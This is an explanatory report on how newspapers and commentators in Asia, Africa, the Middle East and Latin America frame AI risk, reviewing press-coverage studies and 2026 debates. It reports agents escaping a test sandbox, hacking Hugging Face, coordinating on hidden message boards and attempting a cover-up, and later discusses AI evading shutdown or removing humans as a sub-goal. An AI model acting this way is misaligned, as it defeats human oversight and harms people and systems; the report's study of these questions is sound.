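# How AI risk is framed in non-Western national press and public commentary

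## Framing, the non-Western press and the Western debate

"AI risk" loosely refers to the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from fraud and job losses to human extinction. Newspapers, columnists, academics and policy commentators in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America write about these harms, often in response to the same events and the same few American companies that the US and European press covers. They agree with Western writers on some points and disagree on others. Columnists in different countries may take the same warning from a Californian AI lab as a reason to slow down or as a reason to build a national model quickly. Media scholars call this a difference in framing.

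### What a frame is

The most widely used definition of framing comes from the American communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*: selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text. By doing this, a writer can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these, and a text need not do all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it treated a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

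A writer's omissions matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the certain option as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described that same option as 400 deaths, 22% chose it.

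Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text, such as a newspaper article, does not prove that readers adopted it, because readers already have settled ideas of their own. He also objected to researchers who simply count positive and negative statements, because the totals do not show which statements a reader would notice.

### One warning told four ways

One useful example is a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. That July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do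 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei frames AI risk as a technical danger. The problem is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The cause is that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, improves faster than anyone's ability to understand it. This is partly because AI now helps build its own successors ("recursive self-improvement") and partly because companies race each other. Amodei judges building too fast to be reckless, and proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries adopt common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic countries then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not propose to halt training.

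Critics who see a corporate manoeuvre can accept every fact about the hack, but they define the problem as a company asking for rules that would suit it, and the cause as commercial interest. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru told the broadcaster Amy Goodman that the companies' campaign was a ploy of this sort, and contrasted it with holding them liable under existing laws. In this framing, the remedy is to enforce those laws, and Amodei's evaluators start to look like a cost of entry that a small competitor could not afford.

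The same proposal could also support a story about foreign dependence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The newspaper only explained the plan, but a columnist in Lagos or São Paulo could start from that passage and define the problem as a few foreign firms and governments setting the terms of a technology that everyone else rents. The columnist could blame the concentration of chips and models in their hands and call it unfair. The proposed remedies would be domestic computing power, openly available models and a seat at the negotiations, and the column might never discuss whether the swarm is really dangerous.

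Writers worried about growth see the warnings about AI as the problem and continued building as the remedy. President Donald Trump's posts are a clear example. In those reproduced in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called AI takeover a hoax, blamed "Destructive Forces" and described AI and data centres as the greatest engine of economic development in history. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* also reported his plea not to kill the golden goose.

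These remedies conflict because a government cannot both limit the pace of frontier development and remove every obstacle to it. A country that funds a national model may also add a competitor to the race that Amodei wants to slow. The example also shows that geography is a poor guide to frames, since an American president gave the growth version and an American researcher gave the manoeuvre version. Calling a frame non-Western requires evidence that it is more common outside the West or is used differently there.

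### What each kind of text can show

Brause, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication*, criticise studies that treat the press as a single voice, and recommend recording who is speaking separately from what they say. They write about sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared and publicly expressed visions of the society a technology should bring about, but their advice also applies to frames.

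News reports are the easiest texts to collect and to misread. In mid-September the Indian news agency ANI distributed a story about Vice President JD Vance's reply to Amodei. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* and Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) all carried it under almost the same headline. NDTV stated that its staff had edited only the headline, and The Tribune disclaimed responsibility for the content. A researcher who logs these as three articles from two countries has logged one text three times, and it is about an American politician talking on an American podcast. Similarly, El Destape's *Está delirando* reported a quarrel between a French scientist and an American executive to Argentine readers. Such reports show which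 foreign events editors thought worth the space, but not what Indians, Omanis or Argentines think of those events.

An editorial carries more weight because it states the newspaper's own position. It is good evidence of what the owners and senior editors are willing to endorse, but weak evidence of what readers or ministers think. In a country with dozens of competing newspapers, one editorial gives the position of only one of them.

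Columns by outside experts usually contain the fullest arguments, since they have room to give a cause and a remedy as well as a complaint. A column shows that someone holds a view and that an editor thought it worth publishing, but not how many people share it. The view may not be local either, since a professor who writes for a Nairobi paper may work in Boston, and syndicates sell the same column to papers on several continents.

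Commentary in state media shows what officials want readers to hear, or at least will tolerate. The absence of an opinion from these outlets is weak evidence that people do not hold it, because the outlets may not be allowed to publish it. State media also carry plain news, and it is a mistake to read that as doctrine. Vesti.ru's *Трамп*, from the Russian state broadcaster, relayed Trump's dismissal of AI takeover without adding an argument of its own. The choice to run the item may be suggestive, but it is not enough to attribute a position on AI to the Russian government.

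### Where the West ends

In this report, the non-Western press means outlets that publish from outside Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This definition is geographic and does not imply a common culture. It also differs from the "Global South", a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often including China. Commentary covers editorials, signed columns, expert opinion pieces and published interviews.

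Israel falls outside the West on this test, although its technology industry, its universities and much of its commentary have close ties to the United States. Japan is a rich American ally and a member of the G7, and in arguments about dependence or chip controls its interests are often closer to those of the United States than to Indonesia's. But it also has a huge press in its own language and its own traditions of thinking about machines. Many Latin American writers see themselves as heirs to European law, religion and literature, and many, including some of the same people, write from a history of colonial rule and economic dependence. Classifying an Argentine column as "non-Western" therefore doesn't show which background its author is drawing on.

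English-language elite papers such as The Indian Express pose a sampling problem more than a geographic one. They are published in Asia or Africa, but for readers who already follow the American debate, and foreign researchers can search them far more easily than papers in Hindi, Amharic or Indonesian. A study that relies on them will probably overstate how closely a country's debate resembles the Western one. Eastern Europe is also hard to classify. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* comes from Romania, an EU member that the definition leaves outside the West, and retells a report from The Guardian. A difference that appears only in such disputed cases is weak evidence for a claim about the non-Western press.

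### The Western debate in December 2026

Writers in the United States and Europe disagree about whether extinction and loss of control deserve more attention than the harms AI already causes, and whether governments should restrain frontier development or race ahead with it. The debate was unusually intense in the autumn of 2026, so headlines from that period don't show how often Western papers normally mention extinction.

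It began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* put the posts at more than 125 million views. Coxon's claim is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

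Both men qualified the claim. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and saw the danger in superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quoted at length. Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Amodei's essay followed on September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it, and Altman promised outside evaluators the same access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported.

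Critics have found the 10% figure easy to attack. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls extinction forecasts prophecies because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* likewise treats the percentages as guesses presented as mathematics. This criticism seems right about precision, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of zero. Vermeer's own team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering as routes to extinction and conceded that they could not rule extinction out.

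People also disagree about what the summer's incidents prove. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing them, were leaky and badly designed. That explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* drew on an outside investigation which found that some 1,200 agents had used secret message boards they had made to plan the Hugging Face attack and then an attempted cover-up. LeCun's defenders can reply that the agents were still pursuing the test result their operators had set them. Amodei's side thinks this pattern, in which a system pursues a narrow goal by means nobody wanted,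 is the thing to fear in stronger systems.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that even if one grants a hostile superintelligence, nobody has convincingly explained how it would kill every human being. Coxon has partly conceded this, admitting, according to Digi24, that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, goes further and expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. That argument is weaker because it assumes that intelligence brings such values, which is the point in dispute.

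Many readers suspected marketing. Coxon's case fits that suspicion poorly. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Big Technology adds that talk of a pause threatens both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Neither point rules out regulatory capture, because a company can believe its own warning and still profit from the rules that follow.

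Many critics consider the whole subject a distraction. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues from the American left that AI is already doing visible damage in fields including war and health care, and the Los Angeles Times column points to job losses and the environmental cost of data centres. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the framing itself, complaining that journalists let the industry decide who counts as an expert. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who says that journalists credulously accept the claims of boosters and doomsayers from inside the companies and set critics apart as "sceptics".

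The White House rejects new restraints for more than one reason. Trump denies the danger. Vance accepts that it may be real and vouched for Amodei's sincerity, but told the companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein and to give defensive tools to the firms asking for them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist and create a Cabinet-level agency. Common Dreams reported that calls for a pause revived in late November after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down, and called for an immediate stop to new frontier training and a deal with China. Opponents of a slowdown say it would let China reach superintelligence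 first.

Party loyalty predicts little about how Western commentators frame AI risk. The Nation and Jacobin both belong to the American left, but The Nation's columnist wants readers to fear rogue agents, while Jacobin's wants them to look at the damage around them. Franzen, a self-described progressive, agrees with Trump on extinction but names human misuse of AI as the real danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics dismissing Coxon by reflex and criticizes that reflex as too comfortable. A commentator in Beijing or Nairobi who rejects "the Western view" of AI risk could therefore mean any of these views.

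## What studies of newspaper coverage have measured

Researchers who compare AI coverage across countries usually collect thousands of articles, sort them into categories with software and compare each category's share. Some count the harms that articles mention, while others measure how hopeful or fearful the coverage is. The two kinds of results need to be considered separately, because a newspaper's coverage can be hopeful about AI overall and still focus mainly on job losses when it mentions harms.

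### Harms in 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest comparison of harms. The researchers searched GDELT, a global database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "facial recognition" and "driverless car". They kept only national news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

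They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of every harm in each article, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two authors sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

Societal risks such as lost jobs, financial instability, deception and election interference appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI appeared in 14.2%, content safety risks such as hate speech and child abuse material in 8.3%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Environmental risks were the least common, at 1.86%. An article could fall into more than one category.

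In these outlets, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risks. They were the most common category in every region, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Africa had the highest share for societal risks (55.6%) and the lowest for existential risks. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share for existential risks, at 9.0% each, compared with 6.7% in North America. Jacobin's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms therefore doesn't fit this coverage well.

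The Middle East's 9.0% is higher than the figure for North America, where the leading companies are, but this is only weak evidence against the view that extinction is mainly a Western preoccupation. The study's "Middle East" consists of Israel and Turkey, and Israel supplied 1,373 of the 1,488 articles. Probably only about 300 of the articles reported any harm, so the 9.0% rests on roughly 30 articles. The African sample is also thin. Its 1,693 articles come from four countries, and more than half are Nigerian. If they reported harm at the overall rate, each percentage point represents six or seven articles.

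An outlet's political leaning can matter as much as its region. Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1% of articles reporting harms from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones, a gap the same size as the one between Europe and North America. The figure was 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand. Centre-right outlets supplied 72% of the Middle Eastern articles, so the politics of one or two newspapers may explain part of that region's high figure.

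The percentages also measure attention to a harm rather than belief in it. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to summarise every harm an article described, so a column that mocks the fear of extinction can still count as coverage of that harm.

### Six countries compared

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined the harms in 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Israel and South Africa. They sorted these harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

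Socioeconomic and environmental harms varied most between countries. They appeared in 44.7% of South African articles that reported a harm, 37.4% of American, 36.8% of British, 34.6% of Australian, 28.9% of Indian and 25.2% of Israeli ones. The researchers ran a chi-square test on each category, which compares the number of articles in each country with the number expected if country made no difference. For socioeconomic and environmental harms, the statistic was 54.76 with five degrees of freedom, a value that chance alone would produce less than 0.1% of the time.

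The results were about as clear for malicious use (46.9), AI system safety (28.88) and discrimination and toxicity (25.96). They were weaker for misinformation (12.69, p = 0.026) and for harms from human-computer interaction, such as over-reliance (11.17, p = 0.04), and neither of these two would remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests. Countries did not differ significantly on privacy and security.

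A significant chi-square result shows only that at least one country differs from the others, not that Western countries differ from non-Western ones. The rankings here do not divide that way. South Africa ranks highest for socioeconomic harms and India and Israel rank lowest, with the three Western countries in between. For malicious use, which covers disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, the highest and lowest shares are both from Western countries, Australia (38.7%) and the United States (31.1%). Israel had the highest share for discrimination and toxicity (25.9%) and India the lowest (15.5%).

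The percentages for AI system safety were highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.1%) and lowest in India (14.8%) and Australia (14.4%). This category includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also ordinary unreliability and opaque decisions, so it is a poor measure of existential risk.

Allaham and colleagues suggest that debates about social justice may explain the South African figure, and that the conflicts in the Middle East may explain Israeli attention to discrimination and toxic content. They also say they lack the local expertise to test such explanations. Part of India's position may have a simpler explanation, because its articles list fewer harms. Indian and Israeli articles that reported harm averaged about 2.6 harms each, against 3.0 to 3.1 in the other four countries. An article that lists fewer harms falls into fewer categories, which lowers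 a country's percentage in nearly every category. After a rough adjustment for this, most of India's gap with Britain and Australia on socioeconomic harms disappears, while South Africa still stands out.

### Choosing the denominator

The 7.24% figure is the share of articles that reported some harm, though it is easy to misquote as the share of AI coverage that concerns extinction. It represents about 1,180 of 16,312 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 that the researchers collected. Counting individual harms instead of articles gives 1,647 out of 47,731, or 3.5%. Even the 2.8% depends on the search terms, which included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" and so may have matched articles that hardly discuss AI.

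Percentages based only on articles that report a harm cannot show how positive a country's press is, because they leave out the articles where enthusiasm would show. For example, two newspapers might each publish 100 articles on AI. One reports a harm in 10 of them and mentions jobs in five of those. The other reports a harm in 80 and mentions jobs in 40 of those. In both newspapers, 50% of the articles that report a harm mention jobs, although the second newspaper's coverage is far gloomier.

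Combining the two papers by Allaham and colleagues recovers some of this information. The 27-country study lists how many articles it collected from each country, and its counts for the six countries in the other study add up to exactly 31,252, the number of articles that study started with. The six-country paper is therefore a second analysis of part of the same collection and cannot independently confirm the first. But the match makes it possible to calculate how often each country's outlets reported any harm.

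| Country | Articles collected | Articles reporting a harm | Share reporting a harm | Socioeconomic and environmental harms, % of harm-reporting articles | The same, % of all articles collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 484 | 206 | 42.6% | 44.7% | 19.0% |
| United States | 18,399 | 7,983 | 43.4% | 37.4% | 16.2% |
| United Kingdom | 4,846 | 2,114 | 43.6% | 36.8% | 16.1% |
| Australia | 1,193 | 561 | 47.0% | 34.6% | 16.3% |
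| India | 4,957 | 1,255 | 25.3% | 28.9% | 7.3% |
| Israel | 1,373 | 266 | 19.4% | 25.2% | 4.9% |

Indian outlets reported a harm in about a quarter of their articles and Israeli outlets in about a fifth, while the other four countries ranged from 43% to 47%. Among articles that reported a harm, India's share covering socioeconomic harms was about eight points below that of the United States. Because Indian outlets reported harms less often, their share among all articles collected was less than half the American one. South African outlets reported harms about as often as Western ones, so this measure doesn't separate Western from non-Western countries either.

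An article that mentions no harm is not necessarily enthusiastic about AI. It may be a notice about a new phone or, in Israel's case, a war report that matched "weapons system", so the Israeli figure is probably too low. India's gap is harder to dismiss because it is based on nearly 5,000 articles, but a few outlets that publish a lot of short technology news could still produce it.

### Hope and fear

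Studies of tone find a clearer divide. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compares British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers using content analysis and topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together. The study found that British and American papers were more dystopian and focused on displaced workers and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers were more utopian and wrote about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress.

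The Indian half of this finding fits the low rate of harm reporting in the table. The Western fears concern lost jobs and misinformation, which are present or near-term harms. The measured contrast is between newspapers that dwell on these harms and newspapers that dwell on national opportunity. This differs from the contrast people often describe, in which the West worries about extinction and the Global South worries about damage already happening.

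Bárbara María Farías Mota reached a similar conclusion with a larger group of countries. Farías Mota applied topic modelling and sentiment analysis, which scores the emotional tone of words, to 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026) summarises the study as finding fundamentally different narratives in the two groups. Southern coverage was more hopeful about AI, especially as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology.

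Farías Mota also traced how AI became a political subject. One turning point was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a consultancy's use of Facebook data drew attention to the influence of algorithms on elections. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years. Rivalry between the United States and China became one of the main storylines, often presented as a race or a matter of national security.

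Farías Mota attributes the divergence to North and South being at different stages of adopting AI, which people in the North use at about twice the rate of people in the South. If that explanation is right, the gap is partly a matter of timing, and Southern coverage should become more critical as use spreads. If the gap persists once adoption evens out, lasting differences in interests or values become a more likely explanation. A pooled comparison of two groups of six newspapers cannot show which explanation is right, and it may also hide large differences within the South, like the one between India and South Africa.

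The media-analysis company Carma also found mostly positive coverage in its 2025 monitoring. It classed 57% of the coverage in 12,000 articles from 37 markets as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. European coverage was cautious, while outlets in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development. Chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators, so part of what looks like a national mood may come from whom journalists quote. Carma also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that the media overstated public excitement in most of them, so newspaper coverage is not a reliable measure of a country's opinions.

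### An assumption that newspapers share

João C. Magalhães and Rik Smit instead looked for similarities in coverage across countries. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covers The New York Times, the Dutch daily De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. It describes the discourse in all three as "open-ended technological inevitability". Journalists assumed that AI would transform society and treated only the direction of the change as uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

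Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the large technology companies, and argues that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to how companies develop and deploy AI. On this view, hopeful and fearful articles can share the flaw of presenting AI as inevitable.

This finding doesn't contradict the studies of tone. A Brazilian columnist who wants the country to catch up and an American one who fears mass unemployment can both assume that AI is unstoppable. Magalhães and Smit compared journalists' assumptions, whereas topic models and sentiment scores mostly measure subject matter and mood. Their finding does weaken any claim that the non-Western press discusses AI in entirely different terms. But it comes from three newspapers, and the only non-Western one, Folha, is a leading daily in Brazil's richest city. Its journalists could easily have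 more in common with journalists in New York than with those at a regional paper in the Amazon.

### Missing languages and newspapers

Sampling only English-language articles makes foreign debates look more familiar than they are. The 549 Chinese articles in the 27-country study come from outlets that publish in English, often for foreign readers, and Japan's 1,560 come from a small part of a press that publishes overwhelmingly in Japanese. The study has no articles from Latin America, Indonesia or any Arab country. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge the gap in Latin America, and add that relying on English favours countries with historical ties to Britain, and that this colonial past may affect how those countries see the risks of AI.

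*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* fills part of this gap, covering 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The articles' main themes were education, professional roles, governance and social inclusion, and their tone was cautiously optimistic. That suggests the low share for extinction is not limited to English-language newspapers, although the study relies on GDELT's automatic labels, which are much cruder than reading the articles.

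*Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) compares English and Spanish news and identifies six narratives, including AI versus humans, technology as business, and surveillance. Spanish news includes Spain's, so differences between the languages can't be read as differences between regions. *From industry hype to emerging criticism* (2025) covers only Chile, while *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examines how journalists' language in African online news presents AI as an economic necessity. Single-country studies are better at catching local arguments, but researchers use different categories, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

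Much of the English-language coverage is missing too. The 27-country study had links to 163,314 suitable articles but obtained the text of only 26% of them, because the rest were behind subscription or registration walls or had dead links. Newspapers that charge readers often publish long signed commentary, so the missing articles may include a large share of the fullest arguments. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues also pool news with opinion. Researchers have occasionally studied columns alone, as in Pakistan, but the large comparisons cannot show whether a country's columnists are more worried than its reporters.

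### One newspaper for a whole country

In the six-country study, 148 of the 206 South African articles came from Daily Maverick, and 190 of the 266 Israeli articles came from The Jerusalem Post. India's 1,255 articles came from four websites, with three quarters from the Times of India and NDTV. If Daily Maverick's editors care about inequality, their interest will appear in the chi-square results as a South African trait. The test requires independent observations, but articles from the same newsroom are not independent, so the study overstates the statistical significance of its results.

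Even treated as a random sample, the 206 South African articles have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The true figure for socioeconomic and environmental harms could therefore be about 38%, almost the same as the American figure.

Studies can also assign outlets to the wrong country. The six-country study lists channelnewsasia.com, the website of a Singaporean broadcaster, as American. Its 123 articles are too few to shift the American totals, but that many would matter a good deal in a small country's sample. Syndication is another problem, because the researchers removed websites that mainly distribute press releases, but their published steps do not include removing copies of the same agency story, such as the ANI report on Vance that ran in several newspapers.

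Other studies have the same weakness by design. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), whom Allaham and colleagues cite as one of the few teams to include the Global South, compared frames and sentiment across an unusually wide range of 12 countries, but used only 12 newspapers. One newspaper per country cannot show how much coverage varies within that country. In a more extreme case, Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News*, compared Al Jazeera English, CNA and CNN using 44 stories about AI in journalism. Ten of those stories were from Al Jazeera, so a single story changes Al Jazeera's percentages by ten points.

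### How well the software sorted the harms

Researchers usually grade a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items it put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging in the category that it found). A perfect score is 1. The macro F1, which is the average of the categories' F1 scores with each category counted equally, was 0.60 in the 27-country study and 0.90 in the six-country one, though the 0.90 comes from a test on only 300 harms.

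A score of 0.60 is poor, but GPT-4o did better on existential risks, with an F1 of 0.84 (recall 0.95, precision 0.75). This is surprising because the instructions printed in the paper define "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because the text was copied from a neighbouring category. GPT-4o seems to have sorted by the label instead of the definition. The overall share also looks about right, since existential risks made up 3.6% of the harms that the researchers sorted by hand and 3.5% of those that GPT-4o sorted.

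GPT-4o was much worse at recognising summaries that described no harm. The human coders put 97 of their 1,060 summaries in that category, and the model identified only 5% of those. If the same proportion holds throughout, more than 4,000 of the 47,731 "harms" describe no harm, and the model assigned most of them to a risk category.

GPT-4o's most serious failure for a comparison with the non-Western press was in the category for the concentration of AI resources in a few companies or governments, where complaints about foreign dependence would naturally go. It found only 27% of the cases that the human coders had placed there, so Allaham and colleagues left the category out of the regional results. They also left out a category for unequal access to AI, for similar reasons. The regional comparison therefore cannot show whether African or Asian newspapers write more about dependence than Western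 ones do.

The six-country study doesn't solve this, because its socioeconomic and environmental category combines concentrated power with job losses, the devaluation of creative work, weak regulation, competitive races and pollution. South Africa's high score could come from any of these. The categories in both studies also identify only the problem, while Entman's definition of a frame includes the cause, the moral judgement and the remedy as well. Two articles about lost jobs can differ on all three.

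### Coverage since 2024

Most of these collections end before AI agents became common. Magalhães and Smit's sample ends in September 2023, and *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, which covers 24,827 articles, ends in November 2023. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024, and Farías Mota's data also end in 2024. Publication dates can make the research seem more recent than it is. Al-Zoubi and colleagues' article appeared in January 2026, but the journal had accepted it in December 2024.

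Carma's data stop at the end of 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace, so the 7.24% is a baseline from a quieter period. Extinction almost certainly took up more of the coverage in the autumn of 2026, at least in countries whose newspapers followed the story closely, but none of these studies can show how much more, or whether the increase was as large in Nigeria as in Britain.

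## Extinction and loss of control

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay prompted columns in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and English within weeks. The writers were responding to an argument older than either event, which has three premises and a conclusion:

- **Capability.** AI may come to surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks, perhaps quickly, because AI can help to build better AI.
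- **Divergence.** The goals such a system pursues may differ from the ones people meant it to have.
- **Control.** People may be unable to correct or stop it.
- **Conclusion.** Developers should therefore slow down.

The premises support only the claim about loss of control. Extinction requires a further claim, which Marcus finds unexplained, that a system nobody can stop would kill everyone. The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that a slowdown would help and that rivals would join it.

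Each premise is only a claim that something may happen, so a person can doubt all three and still be worried. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of losing control at 12.5%. At 80% for each premise the chance is 51%, and at 20% it is 0.8%, so a fourfold difference on each premise becomes a 64-fold difference in the result.

### Zeng Yi and other Chinese scientists

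Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, accepts the whole argument. Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed him. China Daily published excerpts in English in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), noting that the views were not necessarily its own.

Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence from superintelligence. He regards the former as a tool that approaches or reaches the human level, and the latter as a life-like, conscious entity that surpasses people in every respect. People would not understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts and would have less control over it. Because it would be so capable, even a slight mismatch with human values could be catastrophic. He concludes that it is better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety.

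Zeng then makes an unusual proposal, that a superintelligence should ideally develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Developers now instil values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail on a superintelligence, and thinks rules imposed from outside will not be enough. But a system with its own morality may reach conclusions that people reject, and if they have kept no way to overrule it, they depend on its being right. They would also need some way to tell empathy from a good imitation.

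He already supported a slowdown in 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen Qiusha (沈, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily that six months would be too short to think through the risks and guard against them, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

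The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three other senior figures. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the same letter but later called for faster work on defences, saying that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, warns that people will lose control of machines that surpass them. He added in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence.

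Huang and Zhou therefore accept the danger but would speed up safety work instead of slowing capability. Zhou's rule could still require a slowdown, because if safety research stalls, staying on the line means holding capability back. According to the essay, Huang's academy has produced little safety research, while Zhou's laboratory is among the most active in China.

Political limits on speech make such statements hard to interpret, and Zhang has a commercial interest as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. But the scientists made most of these remarks in Chinese to domestic audiences, so they were probably not a performance for foreigners.

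*Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) focuses on the control premise. Yang, who works at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees a paradox in "superalignment", the attempt to align a superintelligence, because it requires the weak to defeat the strong. Yang proposes that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should treat "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and switch itself off, without talking people out of the order or copying itself elsewhere. But a system that reliably followed this principle would already be aligned, so the proposal describes the goal well but doesn't explain how to reach it.

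### Whether the argument needs consciousness

Zeng includes consciousness in the definition of superintelligence, but the argument does not need it. The divergence premise requires only that the system pursue some goal, and the control premise requires only that it pursue that goal well enough that people cannot stop it.

In *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* ("AI answered: 'Get rid of humans'"), published on the South Korean site iNews24, Lee Jeong-il (이, 2026) illustrates this risk with an example from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. An AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide works out that people are the main source and, without any malice, adopts their removal as a sub-goal. One objection is that a system clever enough to do this would know that nobody meant it. The usual reply is that a system can know what people meant without being motivated to act on it.

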